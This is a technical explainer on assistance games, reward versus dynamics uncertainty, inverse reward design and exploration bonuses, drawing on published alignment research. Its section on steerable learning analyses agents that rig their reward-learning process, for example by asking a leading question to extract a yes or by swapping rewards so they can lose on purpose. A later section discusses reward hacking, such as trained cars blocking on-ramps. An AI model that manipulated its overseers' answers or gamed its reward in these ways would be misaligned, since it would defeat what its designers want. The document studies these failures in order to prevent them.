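The equivalence relies on an imagined coordinator who, before anyone knows the correct θ, gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one such rule is to prepare bread if the person wants a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup. Four actions and ten values of θ already give 4¹⁰ rules, more than a million, to consider at each step.

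Planning is simpler if the robot treats the person's policy as fixed, because the robot then faces a POMDP in which it is the only decision-maker. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. However, the robot needs an accurate model of how people act.

The algebra does not require the person's private knowledge to be about the reward. In the original game, θ is a reward parameter because it appears in R and in the person's policy but not in T. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms for a game in which the person knows a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only what the person does. Over many rounds, the algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best joint policies, minus a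 shortfall that becomes negligible per round. The paper also contains a proof that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

### When the posterior splits in two

The original game takes the dynamics as known. If they also depend on an unknown parameter ω, the robot needs a joint posterior. After a history h of states and actions, it is

P(θ, ω | h) ∝ P(θ, ω) · Πₜ πᴴ(aᴴₜ | sₜ, θ, ω) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ, ω)

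where Π means that the terms for all steps are multiplied together. The robot's own choices add no term, because it made them without knowing θ or ω.

The posterior splits into a belief about θ times a belief about ω if the prior treats them as independent and each likelihood term depends on only one of them. The transition terms depend only on ω, but the person's policy generally depends on both, because people choose actions for their consequences. A common model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's value to the person and β measures how reliably they choose the best action. Calculating Q requires both the reward and the dynamics.

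The table applies this to five observations, assuming that people answer honestly and know the relevant facts.

| What the robot observes | What the observation is evidence about |
|---|---|
| Its wheels slip on the ramp | Dynamics |
| An engineer reports that the bridge is broken | Dynamics |
| The designer says they mind flattened flowers | True reward |
| The designer walks around the garden | Both |
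| The designer tells the robot to take the long way | Both |

Suppose a gate leads to the flower bed. The robot doesn't know whether the gate is locked or whether the designer minds people crossing the bed. It gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and treats them as independent. The designer knows both answers and would walk straight through if the gate were unlocked and they didn't mind crossing. The robot sees them go around instead.

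This rules out one of the four combinations, and the other three now have a probability of 1/3 each. The probability that the designer minds and the probability that the gate is locked have both risen to 2/3, and the two are no longer independent. If the robot tries the gate and finds it open, it becomes certain that the designer minds, because nothing else would explain the detour. If the gate is locked, that explains the detour, and the probability that the designer minds falls back to 1/2.

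Trying the gate is a physical test, and before the designer's walk it would have revealed nothing about the true reward. After the walk, the result is evidence about the reward too, but a robot that stored only the two separate probabilities would find the gate open and still put the chance that the designer minds at 2/3. So a Bayesian agent that gives reward and dynamics separate parameters can still need a *joint* belief about them.

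Knowing the dynamics removes this coupling. If the robot already knows that the gate is open, the designer's detour is evidence only about their wishes. One approach is therefore to estimate the dynamics first, then infer the reward as if that estimate were exact. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) tests this in a small simulated game between two competing players, with eight states and five actions per player. The error in the inferred reward was almost the same as with the true dynamics. But transition probabilities are easy to estimate in a game that small, so the result is weaker evidence about environments where some actions are rare. Using a single best estimate of whether the gate is locked would also discard the link between the gate and the designer's wishes, which made trying the gate informative.

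What the robot infers about the reward from behaviour also depends on β. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the person's action probabilities unchanged, so behaviour alone can't distinguish strong preferences followed carelessly from weaker preferences followed more reliably. The calculation also needs to use what the person *believes* about the dynamics, which may be wrong, a problem covered in a later section. Much of the theory also assumes that both players see the whole state, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops this assumption. When a person can see something that the robot can't, their actions are also evidence about the hidden part of the state.

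### How the dynamics limit what behaviour can reveal

Even with known dynamics, different goals can call for the same action. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) calculate how much this limits a robot that treats people as if they worked alone. In their setup, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the next block must go on the side for shape A, but for shape B it can go equally well on the side or on top.

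Suppose the person wants A and puts the block on the side. A perfectly rational builder of A would do this with probability 1, and a perfectly rational builder of B with probability 1/2. If the robot's prior for A was b, its posterior is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.3, the posterior probability of A is only 0.46. The robot therefore assigns B the higher probability and puts the next block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If the person had placed a block on top first, the result would also have been B. For any prior b below 1/3, no move the person can make at this point will get them shape A. Assuming that people are more rational wouldn't raise the posterior above 2b/(1 + b), which is the limit for perfect rationality.

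The robot can do better if it assumes, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose, that people anticipate how a simpler robot would interpret their actions. Someone who wants B then has a reason to avoid the ambiguous side placement, so that placement is stronger evidence for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a particular class of games, this reasoning reveals the goal in one step. The two robots reach different conclusions from the same dynamics, prior and human action only because they use different likelihoods.

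### Learning that the agent can steer

So far, the agent's actions have affected what it finds out, but they haven't changed the true reward. That can fail if the designer specifies a procedure for learning the reward and the agent can influence the procedure's result. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a learning process as a rule P(R | h) that gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h. The agent maximises

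Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

over its policies π. In other words, it scores each possible future with the reward function that it would have learned by the end of that future. The policy affects which history occurs, and the history determines which function does the scoring.

The main example is a child who must choose whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer settles which reward function is correct. Banking is the easier goal. The banker function gives 10 in the end, and the doctor function gives 1. Whether the child is really *learning* depends on what the parents would say.

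| What the child believes before asking | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Banker or doctor, equally likely | The same answer as the mother's | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents' answers are independent, each career equally likely | Banker or doctor, equally likely | Banker or doctor, equally likely, but perhaps not the mother's answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
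| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. In the bottom row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and asks the mother because that earns a reward of 10 instead of 1. If asking her also carried a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, the child would still ask her, for a reward of 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would give more reward whichever function is used to judge both choices. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process has this defect under some relabelling of its reward functions.

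A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on which environment the agent is in. An environment, written μ, fixes the probability of every observation that could follow every action, including what each parent would answer. The formal condition is that some fixed rule P(R | μ) exists such that, for every history,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent works out which environment it is probably in and infers the reward from that. If the parents agree, both favor banking or both favor medicine, and the agent can learn which by asking one of them.

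When the answers are independent, no such rule exists. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this environment is still possible and the child is certain of the banker function, so the rule must assign that function to the environment. But if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same environment is still possible and the rule must assign it the doctor function, which contradicts the first assignment.

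Uninfluenceable processes are never riggable. A Bayesian agent's expected posterior equals its current belief, whatever it plans to do, so if the reward is a fact about the environment, the expected reward function is the same for every policy. In the example where both parents are certain to say doctor, the expected reward function does depend on the policy. A Bayesian who knew what the parents would say would already hold the doctor function, but under Armstrong and colleagues' rule, the child keeps an equal mixture of the two reward functions until a parent has spoken. Their simulated agent, in a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south, never asked. It went for the money and scored 4.9 by its own mixed reward function, but −0.1 by the doctor function.

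A learning process that cannot be rigged can still be manipulated. In another example, a coin flip decides both which side an agent plays at chess and whether it is rewarded when White or Black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards so that it earns points when its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

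Armstrong and colleagues prove, as a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of environments. The reward functions in that substitute can be strange. If the parents' answers are independent, one version assigns 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function when both parents would say banker. This gives the correct average after each answer, but it is hard to see as what either parent wants.

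Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by defining the reward as what the agent *would* have learned under some default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour has an incentive to write its own. Telling it to maximise the function that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on removes this incentive. But the designer must choose the default well. If the parents disagree and the default is to ask the mother, her answer is correct by definition. They add that a process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to decide a great deal in advance.

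### A fact about the world outside the dynamics

Even if the true reward is a fact about the environment, reward uncertainty stays distinct from dynamics uncertainty because "environment" has a broader meaning here. It covers everything that affects the agent's observations, including people and what they would say. The agent can split μ into a pair (ω, θ), where ω fixes the physical transitions and θ fixes what the designer wants. The rule P(R | μ) then depends only on θ.

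In the flower-bed example, the two possible environments have the same ω but different θ, so only the designer's reaction differs. P(R | μ) can also assign probability to more than one R, so an agent could know every observation each action would produce and still be unsure of the reward.

An assistance game fits this pattern. θ is fixed before the robot's first move, and if the robot applies Bayes' rule with a correct model of the person, its learning is uninfluenceable. Because θ is fixed in advance, the robot by definition can't change what the person wants. It can still change what the person says, and whether its learning is uninfluenceable in that case depends on the likelihood.

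In the ten-trip example, crossing the flower bed is worth 9 or 0 at even odds, and the known route is worth 5. Suppose the robot can ask the designer a plain question or a leading question without losing any reward. A designer who doesn't mind the crossing always says yes to both. One who does mind always says no to the plain question, but says yes to the leading question 80% of the time to avoid an argument.

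A robot that always takes "yes" to mean that crossing is allowed expects a yes with probability 0.5 from the plain question and 0.9 from the leading one, so its learning is riggable. It values the plain question at 70 and the leading one at 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86, so it asks the leading one. Its average true reward is then 50.

The correct likelihood accounts for people often saying yes to leading questions even when they do mind. After such a yes, a robot using this likelihood puts the probability that crossing is allowed at 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. A crossing is then worth 5 on average, the same as the known route. So the robot values asking the leading question at 50, no more than not asking, and asks the plain question instead.

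## What does a designed reward reveal about what the designer wants?

Writing a reward function is a human action, so a robot can treat the function as evidence of what the designer wants, just as it can with a person's detour around a flower bed or answer to a question. To do this, the robot needs to know how likely a designer with particular wishes would be to write that function. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive this likelihood by assuming that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. A designed reward can therefore be strong evidence of what the designer wants for choices that came up in that environment, while providing no evidence about other choices.

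### From the designer's choice to a posterior

The robot first needs a model of how the designer chose the reward function. The model has four parts: the true reward, a training environment with known dynamics, the set of reward functions the designer could write, and the behaviour she expects each to produce.

In this model, the reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of dirt cells and the number of grass cells on it. If φ lists these counts and w lists their weights, the reward is w·φ. The true weights are w*, and the designed weights are w̃.

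Suppose the designer considers writing w̃. She works out, or sees in testing, how the robot would behave in the training environment with those weights. If φ̃ is the average of the feature counts on the resulting paths, the behaviour is worth w*·φ̃ to her. The likelihood is

P(w̃ | w*, training environment) = exp(β · w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

The normalising constant Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every function that she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to one. As in the earlier model of human actions, β measures how reliably she chooses well, here among reward functions. At β = 0 she picks a function at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives

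P(w | w̃, training environment) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The designed weights affect the posterior only through the behaviour they produce in training. Two reward functions that make the robot take the same paths in training lead to the same posterior, even if one heavily penalises lava and the other ignores it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. A designed reward is similarly informative because the designer chose it over other functions that would have led to different behaviour.

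Inferring the true reward from a designed one depends on knowing which environment the designer had in mind. In inverse reward design, the proxy reward depends on the training environment, so the robot can distinguish weights the designer had a reason to get right from weights that made no difference there. Marklund and colleagues, in their work on proxy rewards and catastrophe, instead assume that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy does not depend on the environment.

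### Dirt, grass and lava

Suppose Alice, the engineer from the lava example, tests her robot on a map with no lava and three routes to the target. The straight route crosses 6 grass cells, the mixed route crosses 6 dirt cells and 2 grass cells, and the detour crosses 12 dirt cells.

The robot knows that each dirt cell has a true reward of −1. It assigns equal probability to grass weights of −1, −2 and −5 and, independently, to lava weights of 0 and −20. That makes six possible true reward functions, and Alice can write any of them. She writes −2 for grass and leaves lava at 0 because she never thought about lava. With this function, the robot takes the mixed route.

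If the robot always takes the best route for the function it has, two of the six functions lead to each route. If β is also 1, the probability that Alice writes a function leading to the mixed route therefore depends only on how much she likes that route compared with the other two.

| True weight for grass | Value of straight route | Value of mixed route | Value of detour | Probability that she chooses the mixed route | Posterior |
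|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | −8 | −12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| −2 | −12 | −10 | −12 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| −5 | −30 | −16 | −12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The robot is now 85% sure that the weight for grass is −2, and the standard deviation of its belief about that weight has fallen from 1.7 to 0.55. But none of the routes contains lava, so every value in the table is the same whether the weight for lava is 0 or −20. Each of those two weights still has a probability of one half, and the standard deviation is still 10. Trusting Alice more, by raising β to 3, increases the probability that the weight for grass is −2 to above 99% but leaves the probabilities for lava unchanged.

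A robot that takes the designed reward literally has no doubt about the true reward. The designed reward is 0 for lava and −1 for dirt, so the robot prefers lava to dirt wherever it finds both.

### The normalising constant

Without Z, the robot would draw the wrong conclusion about grass. The mixed route is worth −8 if grass has a weight of −1, compared with −10 and −16 for the other two weights, so the exponential alone would give −1 a posterior probability of 88%. But if Alice's weight for grass were −1, she would have preferred the straight route. Dividing by Z corrects for this by comparing the behaviour she got with what she could have had.

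With six functions, Z is a short sum. If the weights can take any value in a continuous range, it becomes an integral, and evaluating the function inside the integral at even one point requires solving a planning problem. The robot needs a separate Z for every candidate true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations:

- *Sample-Z* draws a finite number of weight vectors, plans with each of them in the training environment and adds up the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself in the sum.
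- *MaxEnt-Z* adds up exp(w·φ) over the *paths* that the robot could take in the training environment, instead of over the functions that the designer could write, and raises the total to the power β.

MaxEnt-Z turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot plans with the designed reward, treats the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers the true reward from these demonstrations. In the example with Alice, MaxEnt-Z gives the same posterior because each route corresponds to the same number of functions and β is 1.

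### Where a reward is well informed

Dividing the top and bottom of the likelihood by exp(β · w·φ̃) shows what a designed reward can reveal:

P(w̃ | w, training environment) = 1 / Σ exp(β · w·(φ̃′ − φ̃))

The sum runs over all the functions the designer could have written, and φ̃′ denotes the feature counts each would have produced. The true weights are now multiplied only by *differences* between feature counts. If a feature's count is the same for all these functions, its weight keeps its prior distribution, unless it depends on other weights under the prior.

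A feature can therefore be present throughout training and its value still be unknown. If all three of Alice's routes began with two cells of gravel, the gravel would add the same amount to each route's reward and wouldn't affect which route was best. Two features that always occur together cause a similar problem. If two sensors both detect the target and always agree in training, the robot's behaviour depends only on the sum of their weights, so the designed reward doesn't reveal which sensor to trust when they disagree.

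The true reward is *well informed* at a place if the posterior is narrow on the differences in reward between the robot's options there. Suppose the robot can cross either 3 grass cells or 5 dirt cells on a new map. The dirt is better if the weight for grass is −2 or −5, so the robot is 87% sure that it should take the dirt. If it has to choose between 1 lava cell and 5 dirt cells, it is only 50% sure that it should take the dirt.

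Uncertainty about the reward is separate from uncertainty about the dynamics. If the grass and dirt on the new map cover a steep bank, the robot may not know whether its wheels will grip, but it knows the reward for each cell as well as it did on flat ground. With lava on a flat, firm surface, as with the flower bed, the robot knows the dynamics but not the reward. A measure of how unfamiliar a place is would not distinguish these two cases.

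The argument about the steep bank assumes that the features include everything Alice cares about. If spinning wheels tear up the turf and she minds that, the reward on the bank depends on something that never happened in training. A robot that only counts grass cells would be overconfident about that reward.

### When the robot has the training dynamics wrong

The robot calculates φ̃ by planning in the training environment, so its beliefs about what the designer wants depend on its model of how that environment worked. Suppose the straight route passed through a gate that was locked during Alice's tests but is open in the robot's model. With the gate locked, Alice could only have got the mixed route or the detour. She would have preferred the mixed route whether her weight for grass was −1 or −2, and four of the six functions would have led to it. The correct posterior is 50% for −1, 48%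 for −2 and 2% for −5.

The robot instead believes that Alice rejected the straight route, so it is 85% sure that the weight is −2. Its mistake about the gate makes it overconfident about grass, so on the new map it is 87% sure that it should take the dirt, when the evidence supports only about 50%.

The robot should interpret the reward function as it would any other behaviour, using what Alice *believed*, even if she wrongly thought the gate was locked and never ran a test. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) presents a framework that traces some misspecified rewards to users' false beliefs about the agent and uses queries to recover what the users intended.

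Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how large such errors can become when a robot infers rewards from behaviour. Their results are also relevant to MaxEnt-Z, because it reduces inverse reward design to that problem. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 is a very large error. They prove that if the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models of behaviour cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

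A tiny error in the robot's beliefs about the dynamics can matter a lot. Suppose the robot believes that an attempt to drive up a ramp succeeds half the time, and that the reward is x for reaching the top and −x for sliding back. The expected reward for trying is then 0 for every x, so no behaviour could reveal whether x is 10 or 1,000. If the real chance of success is 51%, the expected reward is 0.2 when x is 10 and 20 when x is 1,000.

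The theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so it does not show that the typical error is large. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid some of these problems, as long as the true reward remains in the set. Inverse reward design restricts the set to weighted sums of a fixed list of features. In the gate example, the robot's error about grass is serious, but with only three possible weights it could not have been arbitrarily large.

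### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in *Lavaland*, a set of grid maps with a target, dirt, grass and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that took the designed reward literally with robots that used inverse reward design, with either Sample-Z or MaxEnt-Z. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava.

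There were four conditions, which differed in what the robot could sense.

| Condition | What the robot senses | Why the designed reward fails on lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The weight for lava made no difference in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
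| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with a different distribution for each terrain | The designer fitted the reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target |
| Classifier features | The output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target | The classifier has to give lava one of the three familiar labels |

In the first two conditions, the robots with inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot. The results with raw observations were about as good, even though the robot had no indicator for lava. Many different weightings of the 50 numbers fit the training behaviour equally well, and some of them penalise lava heavily. (The paper presents the shares themselves only as a bar chart.)

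Every method did much worse with classifier features. The robot classifies each cell before evaluating it, so there is a good chance that it labels at least one lava cell as the target, and the literal robot then heads for that cell. Inverse reward design is also harder here because the inference works with terrain that the classifier has already sorted. It has to find a weighting of the raw numbers that reproduces the training behaviour and estimate how uncertain that weighting is.

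These results depend on the planner as well as the posterior. The robots chose paths by their worst case over samples from the posterior, which a later section examines. A robot that planned with the mean reward would have ignored its uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the difference in a small example, with a reward learned from demonstrations instead of from a designed function. One tile on a grid has an unknown reward. Under the mean reward, cutting through the tile is worth 8.0 and going around it is worth 5.2, so the agent cuts through. When the agent maximises the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of cutting through drops to 2.7 and the agent goes around.

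Lavaland is best seen as a first demonstration. The designers were simulated, and the only baseline was a robot that took its reward literally. A simple rule against entering any terrain absent from training should also keep a robot out of lava when the robot has an indicator for lava, so the share of runs that enter lava would not show what inverse reward design adds to such a rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar *good* thing, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the posterior well.

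### Getting more evidence from the designer

Later work mostly tries to get more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment. The robot then infers a single true reward by multiplying the likelihoods of these functions.

User studies compared writing a separate reward function for each environment with writing one function for all of them, on grid maps and on a planning task for a robot arm. In the grid study, 30 participants adjusted sliders to make a robot reproduce a given path on each of five maps. Across the two domains, writing separate functions took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret, the shortfall in true reward, in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some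 of the features. Because the experimenters chose the correct reward, the studies show that people can communicate a given goal more easily with separate functions, but they didn't test whether the method recovers people's own wishes.

Even if the designer makes no mistakes, a designed reward reveals only which behaviour is best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an assistant that buys flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her assistant first picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant switches to a $7 nonstop flight, and she stops there. She had no need to penalise overnight flights in training, so the reward doesn't, and the assistant later buys an overnight flight that she doesn't want.

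In their method, she chooses from small sets of reward functions, including some that lead to poor choices. One question has her choose between a function that would pick the $6 flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her answer shows that she dislikes flying overnight. In tests with simulated designers, small random questions led to better performance in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Choosing the questions for their expected information improved performance further.

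Mindermann and colleagues note that no question of this kind can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. All of Alice's possible functions lead to lava-free routes on her map, so comparing them would not reveal what she thinks of lava unless the robot changed the environment.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes new environments to the designer. It looks for the one where it would learn the most about the true reward from her next reward function, and she then revises her function to work there. In the lava example, the robot could propose a map with a choice between 1 lava cell and 5 dirt cells. If Alice writes a function that leads the robot to choose the dirt, the probability that lava has a weight of −20 rises from 50% to over 99%, even at β = 1.

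He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car changing lanes, first with simulated designers and then with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts' reward functions led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, when the robot chose environments by how informative they were than when it chose them at random or by difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a fairly empty road with two other vehicles where the car crashed.

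If the designer realises that a feature is missing, she can add it, and the robot then recalculates the posterior from all her earlier reward functions. But the robot needs known dynamics or a simulator to work out what behaviour each reward function would produce, and it can only propose environments from the set it has. If nobody thought to include lava in the simulator, the robot can't ask about lava before encountering it in the real world.

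*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a robot that keeps learning the reward after deployment. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches and asks the designer to compare reward functions in each one. It plans cautiously until it knows the answers. In simulated grids, the method identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. Asking about a single environment took about 50 questions to approach the best performance and never identified the reward completely. When new features appeared with each batch, the robot needed about 40 answers.

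These counts come from simulated answers, and the designer has to answer each question separately for every environment in the batch. The cautious planner also sometimes stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal, a problem that Liampas calls "blindness to success".

### What the inference takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list three main limits of their method. First, the inference has to solve planning problems repeatedly, which is slow in complex environments. Second, the true reward, or something close to it, must be a weighted sum of the available features. If the robot sensed terrain only as red, green and blue values, for example, probably no weighting of the three colours would match what Alice wants. Third, the model of the designer's errors is simple and doesn't account for systematic mistakes.

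Systematic mistakes are especially harmful when the robot combines several designs. If Alice's true weight for grass is −5 but she writes −2 without checking what the robot does, the posterior gives the correct weight a probability of 2%. Ratner and colleagues' formula treats each design as independent evidence, so if she makes the same mistake on five similar maps, each map multiplies the odds of −2 over −5 by about 44.

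Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, criticise the assumption that a designed reward produces nearly optimal behaviour in training, which does not hold in the benchmarks they use. For example, a designer who wants traffic to flow may reward a high average speed, and the trained cars may block the on-ramps to keep the motorway clear. A robot that assumed the designer had chosen her reward well would conclude that she probably approves of blocking the ramps.

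One method keeps the designed reward and learns a correction to add to it. People compare paths produced by the current reward with paths from a separate reference policy. Where their preferences conflict with the designed reward, training favours lowering the reward of the path they rejected over raising the reward of the one they preferred, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a function that gives too much reward to something. The method matched or outperformed every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and generally needed far fewer comparisons.

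Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid a Bayesian prior because designers may find it hard to provide one. Their method therefore produces a single corrected reward function, without a posterior to show which parts of it the comparisons never tested. If people never compared a path that crossed lava, the corrected function would still assign lava a specific reward value.

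## Why does merging the two make an agent explore where it cannot learn?

Many learning algorithms make an agent explore by adding an *exploration bonus* to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. The bonus should shrink as the agent tries those actions and learns what they do. But if part of the bonus comes from uncertainty about what the designer wants, trying them may not reduce that part. The agent can then keep exploring indefinitely without learning anything.

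### Optimism and counting

A Bayes-adaptive agent needs no exploration bonus, but its plans are rarely practical to compute. A common shortcut is to plan with the mean reward and mean dynamics, as if the agent would never learn anything more, and to add a bonus to make up for ignoring future learning.

The usual justification for the bonus is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The agent values each action near the top of the range that its evidence allows, then picks the action with the highest value. If the estimate was right, the agent has found a good action. If it was too high, the agent can lower it and try something else, but only if it sees the disappointing reward.

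A standard example is MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), which Strehl and Littman published in 2008. The agent plans with

R̃(s, a) = R̄(s, a) + β / √N(s, a)

where R̄ is the average reward it has seen for the action, N counts how often it has taken the action, and β sets the size of the bonus. If N starts at 1 and β is 3, the bonus is 3 before the first try, 1 when N reaches 9 and 0.3 when N reaches 100. A single bonus covers uncertainty about both the reward and the transitions, because each visit supplies a sample of each.

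The bonus works well in the ten-trip bridge example. A robot that plans with averages values crossing at 4.5 and the known route at 5, so it never tries the bridge. With a bonus of 3, it values crossing at 7.5, so it crosses once and finds out whether the bridge is sound.

Counting works less well on the noisy route, where the robot already knows the exact odds and has nothing left to learn. The route is worth 4.5 per trip, but the bonus shrinks only as the trip count rises, so the robot would take the route 35 times before the bonus fell to 0.5 and the known route looked equally good.

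### Bonuses from the posterior

A Bayesian agent can avoid this by calculating the bonus from its posterior. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2010, use

bonus(s, a) = β_R · σ_R(s, a) + β_P · √( Σₛ′ σ²_P(s′ | s, a) )

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the action's average reward, and σ_P is the standard deviation of its belief about each transition probability. The constants β_R and β_P weight the two terms. Sorg and colleagues point out that the standard deviations measure the agent's ignorance of the model. Both tend towards zero as the agent gains experience, however random the world is.

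On the noisy route, both terms are therefore zero from the start. For the bridge, the robot's beliefs about the probabilities of getting across and of failing each have a variance of 0.25, so the square root of their sum is 0.71. For the flower bed, σ_R is 4.5. With β_P = 4.24 and β_R = 2/3, both the bridge and the flower bed get a bonus of 3. One crossing removes the bonus for the bridge, but whether it also does so for the flower bed depends on what the robot counts as evidence.

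Sorg and colleagues tested their variance-based bonus in *Hunt the Wumpus*, a game set in a 16-square cave. The agent has one arrow to kill a monster. It can smell the monster from a neighbouring square and feel a breeze next to a pit, but can't see either. A clue in one square changes what the agent should believe about others, and the bonus takes this into account. Over 500 games, the agent with this bonus averaged 0.508, compared with about 0.29 for agents with count-based bonuses and 0.27 for an agent with no bonus.

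When the count-based bonus was large, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions that gave it no information, such as turning in circles. The variance-based agent did better but sometimes kept locating pits after it had found the monster, when that knowledge was no longer useful. The reward was known in this game, so only the transition term contributed to the bonus.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, combine both kinds of uncertainty in one quantity:

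U(s, a) = η · ( √E_T(s, a) + √E_R(s, a) )

E_T and E_R measure how much the models that the agent considers possible disagree about the next state and the reward. If variance is the measure, the square roots are standard deviations. The factor η sets the scale. Instead of adding U to the reward, EUBRL takes a weighted average:

guided reward = (1 − P) · mean reward + P · U

The weight P is U divided by the largest value U can take, which usually comes from the prior. When the agent knows little about an action, its estimate of the reward is unreliable, so it mostly ignores the estimate and explores. As U falls, the agent relies more on the estimate.

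Ma and Lee prove that, for a broad class of priors, the regret of EUBRL grows at nearly the slowest rate that any algorithm can guarantee. In a five-state task where a small immediate reward distracts from a larger distant one, EUBRL collected a total reward of 3,473 over 1,000 steps, on average. Agents using Sorg and colleagues' bonus and a count-based bonus collected 3,465 and 3,462, so the three are practically tied given the standard errors. An agent without a bonus collected 3,078. On a task with two loops, where the better loop gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1, EUBRL scored 395 and the agent without a bonus scored 233.

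### What a visit has to reveal

All these methods rely on each visit reducing the agent's uncertainty about both the transitions and the reward. Sorg and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of a *known* action, which is one the agent has sampled often enough to keep the bonus below a chosen threshold with high probability. Their guarantee limits how many steps the agent does badly on, and the limit grows with the total number of samples needed over all states and actions.

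If the agent knows that the world is deterministic, one sample of each action is enough, as on the bridge. But no number of trips across the flower bed will reveal whether the designer minds, so the limit on samples is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

Ma and Lee's guarantee requires the agent's uncertainty to shrink in proportion to 1/√n after n visits. Their agent updates its beliefs after every step using the reward and the next state. If visits provide evidence only about the next state, E_T shrinks but E_R does not. An agent that keeps only their combined value can't tell that further visits won't reduce the remaining uncertainty.

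### A bonus on the flower bed

Suppose the robot gives a first crossing of the flower bed a bonus of 3. What happens next depends on what it treats as evidence about the true reward. The table compares three rules. The second uses the normal belief from the earlier example with a designed reward of 9, and sets the noise variance to 1 and the bonus to two-thirds of the standard deviation. The third uses the count-based bonus.

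| What the robot counts as evidence | Estimate plus bonus at the start | After 35 crossings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the designer's words and behaviour | 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 | 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 | Crosses on every trip |
| The number that the designed reward gives | 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 | 9.0 + 0.1 = 9.1 | Crosses on every trip |
| Every crossing, whatever it reveals | 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.0 | Has no reason to continue |

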